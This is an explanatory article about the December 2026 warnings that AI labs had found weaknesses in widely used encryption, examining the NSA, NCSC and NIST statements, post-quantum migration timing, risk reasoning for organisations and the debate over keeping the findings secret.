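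Elliptic-curve cryptography is newer than RSA and uses smaller keys. In 2005 the US National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and protects American secrets, urged people to switch from RSA to it. In 2015 the agency advised those who had not switched to wait, because a large enough quantum computer would break both methods. In 2024 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the first standards designed to resist attacks by such a computer. The main ones use lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

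By December 2026, governments already had timetables for moving to these "post-quantum" standards. In June, President Trump signed an order giving US agencies until 2035 to finish, with deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Britain wanted its highest-priority systems to move by the end of 2030.

### Six days of warnings

On 30 November, Anthropic published a theoretical attack on lattice cryptography, the basis of the new standards. It had first shown the work to the US government and outside cryptographers in the Cryptography Incident Review Group. Anthropic said the attack had no practical consequences for today's systems but lowered its long-term confidence in "structured" lattices, a type with extra regularity. Bellovin wrote on SMBlog that using the attack would take a quantum computer noticeably larger than the universe. Any cryptographer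 could read the papers and check this.

Two days later the NSA told operators of national security systems, which hold the government's most sensitive information, to "immediately accelerate" their move to the new standards. Its press release explained that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. The agency wrote that these discoveries, alongside quantum computers, presented "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information" (quoted at length in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*).

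The NSA also signed a second statement that day, with the White House cyber office and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). In it, the three bodies judged that the advances did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". Neither statement named an algorithm or mentioned Monday's research. Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle then issued their own statement supporting faster upgrades (Paoletto, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*).

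Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, wrote that evening that he knew more from a briefing but could not give all the details. He advised people to assume the problem concerned anything using RSA or elliptic curves. In a post he later deleted, he suggested the findings were worse than a break of RSA-2048, a common form of RSA. He then told people to follow the NSA's guidelines, which *Pointers to cryptographic analysis* (Shostack, 2026) called "not very clear".

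On Thursday Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told journalists that the discovery was new and valid, concerned algorithms in current use, and was separate from Monday's research. He would not name the algorithms. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. Whitehouse saw no immediate threat and did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it.

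Late that day NIST (2026), which sets American civilian encryption standards, announced that it had assessed the research Anthropic reported and still had confidence in the new standards. But the security researcher Christopher Soghoian pointed out in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026) that this seemed to refer only to Monday's papers, so NIST had apparently said nothing about the discovery that was causing the alarm.

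On Saturday 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. In a joint statement published by Anthropic (2026), the companies said that the weaknesses lay in the underlying mathematics and had always existed, did not affect NIST's new standards, and were unrelated to the lattice papers. They would not publish their methods or say exactly when they had found the weaknesses.

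### What the experts made of it

Until Saturday, people who didn't know the secret had to rely on hints. Matthew Garrett, a security developer, reported that readers had taken the NSA's release to mean anything from "All cryptography is broken" to "Everything is fine" (Garrett 2026, *What do we do with keys?*).

Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, published the most detailed reading within hours of the release. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) noticed that the agency had told operators to look for elliptic curves other than the larger P-384 and P-521, but not for RSA, and that it accepted larger RSA keys as a stopgap. He concluded that the companies had probably found a way to attack the common 256-bit elliptic curves using ordinary computers. He thought a quantum attack was unlikely because nobody had mentioned any big advance in building quantum computers.

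This was careful reasoning, but the clue has another possible explanation. Garrett noted that the NSA typically recommends only one algorithm from each broad family, so leaving one off its list does not mean it is insecure. Matishak and Martin reported that the guidance did not describe any of the listed algorithms as broken, and that none of them was approved for US national security systems at the time. Valsorda may well be right, but neither the companies nor the agencies had confirmed it by 7 December.

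Bruce Schneier, a well-known security writer, added that a reliable source had told him a widely used 256-bit curve, P-256, was broken. He warned that cryptographers use that word differently from other people, as Soghoian recounts. To a cryptographer, an algorithm is broken if an attack takes clearly fewer steps than its designers intended, even if nobody could afford to run it. The best published attack on a 256-bit curve takes roughly 2¹²⁸ steps. Suppose an attacker had machines that could do a billion billion steps a second:

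| Steps the attack needs | Time to find one key |
|---|---|
| 2¹²⁸ | About 11 trillion years |
| 2¹⁰⁰ | About 40,000 years |
| 2⁸⁰ | About two weeks |

A cryptographer could call the curve broken in either of the last two cases, but only one would let a rich government read a rival's messages this winter, and even that would take two weeks of enormous computing effort per key. An official who hears that an algorithm is broken should therefore ask how many steps the attack takes and how much it would cost to run them.

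Investors had even less to go on than engineers. Sabin (2026) reports in *AI's growing "cry wolf" problem strikes again* that cryptocurrencies lost about $200 billion within 24 hours. Bitcoin owners authorise payments with elliptic-curve signatures, so their fear was understandable. Sabin also reports that bitcoin had fallen more than 40% since 4 September, but some of that fall came long before the warnings, so it is a poor measure of the damage they did.

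*The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) described a week in which seemingly mixed messages left even cybersecurity experts struggling to judge how serious the threat was. Rumours had also circulated that AI was close to solving P versus NP, the problem of whether every answer that is quick to check is also quick to find. By Saturday a US official felt the need to tell reporters that people did not have to hoard food.

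### Whether the two American statements contradict each other

Read strictly, the joint statement and the NSA's advisory don't conflict. A threat that is not "immediate and widespread" could still be significant, because it may be immediate but narrow, or widespread but years away. Valsorda preferred the first reading, in which the attack is barely practical and only a few organisations could pay for it. He also thought the joint statement was meant for the general public, and the NSA's advisory for people who run sensitive systems.

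Bellovin put more weight on how long information must stay secret. Spies can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them once they have the means. The NSA, he notes, has secrets it wants to keep for 75 years or more, while most people don't care who reads their shopping history that far in the future.

The cryptographer Michele Mosca devised a simple test for this problem. Let x be the number of years a message must stay secret, y the years until its owner finishes upgrading, and z the years until somebody can break the old encryption. A message sent just before the upgrade must stay secret until year x + y, so some of the owner's messages are in danger if

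x + y > z

Suppose, purely for illustration, that an upgrade takes four years and that a practical attack is ten years away:

| Message | Years it must stay secret (x) | x + y | In danger after ten years? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping order | 1 | 5 | No |
| Company's research plan | 8 | 12 | Yes, if sent after the second year |
| Name of an intelligence source | 75 | 79 | Yes |

On these figures, both American statements are correct. The shopper is safe, but the spy agency is already losing secrets because an upgrade can't protect a message somebody has already recorded. The company could protect all its plans by upgrading within two years instead of four.

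The test works differently for digital signatures, which prove that a message or a software update comes from the right source. Nobody can use a future attack to forge an update that a hospital installed last year. Signatures are safe if the upgrade is finished before such an attack is possible, but if it isn't, an attacker could send malicious software that looks genuine. Valsorda thought replacing signatures had also become urgent.

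The two statements are therefore consistent, but readers had to work that out for themselves. The NSA addressed its release to operators of national security systems, but wrote that "nearly every other facet of modern technology" also depends on cryptography. The joint statement was meant to be calming, but it also included a call for industry to upgrade quickly. Both appeared on the NSA's website on the same day, and neither included an explanation for the difference in tone.

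Officials probably had time to do better. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report published by Geo News, cites sources who said that Anthropic stopped its AI-powered cryptography research in October and Google stopped its own in November, both at the NSA's request. This suggests that the agency knew it had a serious problem weeks before it warned the public.

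### Whether Britain's word was independent confirmation

Whitehouse's statement helped because he distinguished the new discovery from Monday's papers two days before the companies did. It is less clear how much his statement adds to the evidence that the discovery is real.

The NCSC did not make the discovery itself, and Whitehouse referred questions about who did to the NSA. If British cryptographers received the method and worked through it, their verdict is close to an independent check. They could have tried it on a small key, where the answer is easy to confirm. If they received only a summary and trusted their closest ally, they were like Zoe repeating what Omar had told her, and their agreement barely changes the odds. The NCSC is part of GCHQ, Britain's code-breaking agency, so it certainly has people who could check the method, but Whitehouse's reported remarks don't show whether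 they did.

His other claim, that there was no immediate threat, is harder to check. It depends partly on how much computation the attack needs, which mathematicians can estimate, and partly on whether anyone else has found it. Britain relies on intelligence to judge the second part, and shares much of that intelligence with the United States.

The eight companies do not provide eight independent confirmations either. Two of them had found the weaknesses, Cloudflare had relied on a briefing, and several sell the cloud services that customers would upgrade.

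The two laboratories' separate discoveries are better evidence, because neither was repeating the other. The laboratories did not specify in their statement whether they found the same weakness or different ones. If they found the same one, that strongly suggests that it is real and that a third laboratory could find it.

Outsiders could not judge the mathematics, so of the kinds of evidence Goldman listed, they had to rely mainly on the companies' interests and records. Anthropic and OpenAI moved the upgrade of their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027, and Google and Mozilla also sped up theirs. These actions were also evidence that the warnings were sincere, because upgrades are expensive and disruptive, and a company that only wanted attention could have got it more cheaply.

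### How to act without knowing the flaw

A hospital manager who read the warnings on 2 December did not know which algorithm was weak, but could still work out most of what to do by comparing the possibilities:

| Where the weakness might be | Sensible response |
|---|---|
| Common elliptic curves | Move to the new standards, with larger curves or RSA as a stopgap |
| RSA as well | Move to the new standards even faster, since the stopgaps may fail |
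| The new lattice standards | Don't rely on the new standards alone |

The first two rows lead to the same decision, so the manager did not need to know which was true before starting. The third would have reversed the advice. The most useful fact officials could have published was therefore that the discovery did not affect the new standards. The NSA implied this by recommending those standards. But many people had read on Monday that AI had found an attack on lattices, and on Wednesday the government told them to move to lattices as fast as possible. The companies did not confirm that the new standards were unaffected until Saturday.

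Even without that assurance, the manager could hedge by using a hybrid connection, in which two computers combine an old method with a new one and an attacker has to break both. If the old method had a 50% chance of failing within ten years and the new one a 5% chance, and the failures were unrelated, the chance of losing both would be 2.5%. Hybrids also answer some of the worry about trusting young algorithms, which Schneier (2026) raised in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* when he wrote that the NSA's release surprised him. The NSA had previously advised against hybrids, and Valsorda took its decision to allow a widely available one as a sign of how rushed it was.

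The threshold formula supports the same conclusion. Organisations would have to replace their encryption within a few years anyway, so C is only the extra cost of doing it sooner. That makes the threshold probability low, so a manager could reasonably act on a warning that was only fairly likely to be right.

Speed has its own risks, though. Soghoian feared a rushed version of the Y2K preparations, without the years of planning and testing. He cited a recent Federal Aviation Administration outage as a warning of what can happen when people change a network. A hospital that replaced everything in a week might well harm itself more than a spy agency would harm it.

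A sensible manager would first list where the hospital uses encryption, then protect the connections that carry patients' records, and test each change before making the next. The manager would also ask suppliers for "cryptographic agility", the ability to change algorithms without rebuilding the system. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, described agility as the real measure of readiness, and the NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* treats it as part of the upgrade. Agility would still be useful if the next discovery did affect the new standards.

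This also explains how two governments could set different timetables after receiving the same news. The United States told operators of its most sensitive systems to speed up at once. Britain kept its 2030 deadline but stressed it was not optional. Whitehouse said post-quantum encryption already protected about 70% of British internet traffic, and people whose devices update automatically would get the rest of the protection without doing anything.

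Some decisions did depend on the details. An engineer deciding whether to switch off 256-bit curves that night, which would cut off older devices, needed to know whether the attack took two weeks or 40,000 years, and so did anyone with savings in bitcoin. Tsai quotes a report that 50 bitcoins moved from each of four wallets, untouched since the currency's first year, to more secure addresses within hours of the warning. Nobody without access to the secret can say whether the owners were prudent or panicked.

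### The case for secrecy

Companies usually tell a software maker privately about a flaw, wait for the repair, and then publish. But no single company can repair a mathematical weakness in encryption. Millions of organisations have to change their systems, and some will take years. If Anthropic and OpenAI published the method now, attackers could use it against everyone who had not finished.

Even a partial description can help an attacker, because a research team that knows a particular curve has a weakness will look much harder for it than one that merely hopes so. Geo News reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called code-breaking research a "huge national security issue" and said the government was right to decide who sees what and when. The companies say they have restricted access to the findings and are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping customers develop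 similar attacks.

### The case against

Secrecy works only while nobody else makes the discovery. Two American laboratories reported discoveries of this kind within months, and foreign laboratories are working on similar models. Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work in cryptography, argued that week that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from finding the same things. Anthropic and OpenAI cited her in their statement, although they had paused some of that research.

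Secrecy also kept academic cryptographers, the usual experts, largely silent. As Soghoian understood it, those who knew the details had sworn to keep them secret and risked losing access if they spoke. The public therefore heard from people who were guessing or who, like Prince, could say only how worried to be.

The lattice papers show how outside review can help. Outside cryptographers examined Anthropic's result, which posed no practical danger, before the company published it on Monday, and within days independent experts could explain why nobody needed to worry. No outside reviewer reported publicly on the result that mattered much more. The companies could have shown the secret findings to the same cryptographers on condition that they publish only their conclusion, such as "we have checked this, and it does not affect the new standards".

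A zero-knowledge proof might have provided some of the same assurance without reviewers, but only if the companies were willing to reveal which kind of key they could attack.

Soghoian also asked whether the NSA already knew. The agency employs many mathematicians to break codes, and a weakness in other countries' encryption is valuable to it. If it had found this one earlier and kept it secret to use it, the world could have started upgrading sooner. He offered no evidence for this, and Whitehouse called the discovery new, though he could only know what the Americans had shared. Soghoian's concern about the US government's procedure for deciding whether to reveal security flaws is stronger. He thinks it leans towards secrecy and probably doesn't cover attacks on the mathematics of encryption.

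Secrecy is also expanding. Geo News reported on 7 December on proposals to require government security clearances for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry and to give the NSA the first look at significant findings. The agency has shared the proposals with companies, but Reuters could not determine whether they would become formal requirements. Soghoian told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math". One of the sources complained that the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, when some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. Some foreign cryptographers feared that the government would classify their work and forbid them to see it. Industry figures and independent experts insist that such controls would harm national security (Geller (2026), in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions*).

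The case for hiding the method is strong, at least until the most important systems have moved off the affected algorithms, but the case for hiding which algorithms are affected is much weaker. Valsorda used the NSA's own list to make a plausible guess on the first day, and a foreign intelligence agency could have done the same. After that, the secrecy mainly kept hospitals and small companies from planning. A first-look rule would make this worse, because an agency with an interest in breaking codes would decide when everyone else learned that their codes were weak.

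Sabin also raises the risk that people won't believe the next warning. In October, early reports about flaws in PHP, a programming language many websites use, had also made the flaws sound worse than they turned out to be, but a third warning could be accurate.

### The message of 2 December, rewritten

Officials could have combined the two statements without revealing the method or naming an algorithm. This version uses only facts that the agencies, the NCSC or the companies had made public by 5 December:

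> AI companies have found new weaknesses in some of the encryption now in use. The weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the research Anthropic published on Monday. They are not an immediate threat to the public, who should keep installing updates as usual. But adversaries are already storing encrypted data to read later. Operators of national security systems should speed up their move to the new standards now. Anyone who holds other information that must stay secret for many years should protect that first, and test each change before relying on it. We are withholding the details because they would help attackers.

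Each group of readers can find its own instruction, and the sentence about stored data explains why the instructions differ. A date for the next update, which only the agencies could have set, would have improved the message. NIST should have signed it with the other three bodies, because most companies follow NIST's standards rather than the NSA's. If officials had given Cloudflare and the other companies the text at their briefings, Prince could have posted something more useful that night than "it's a big deal".
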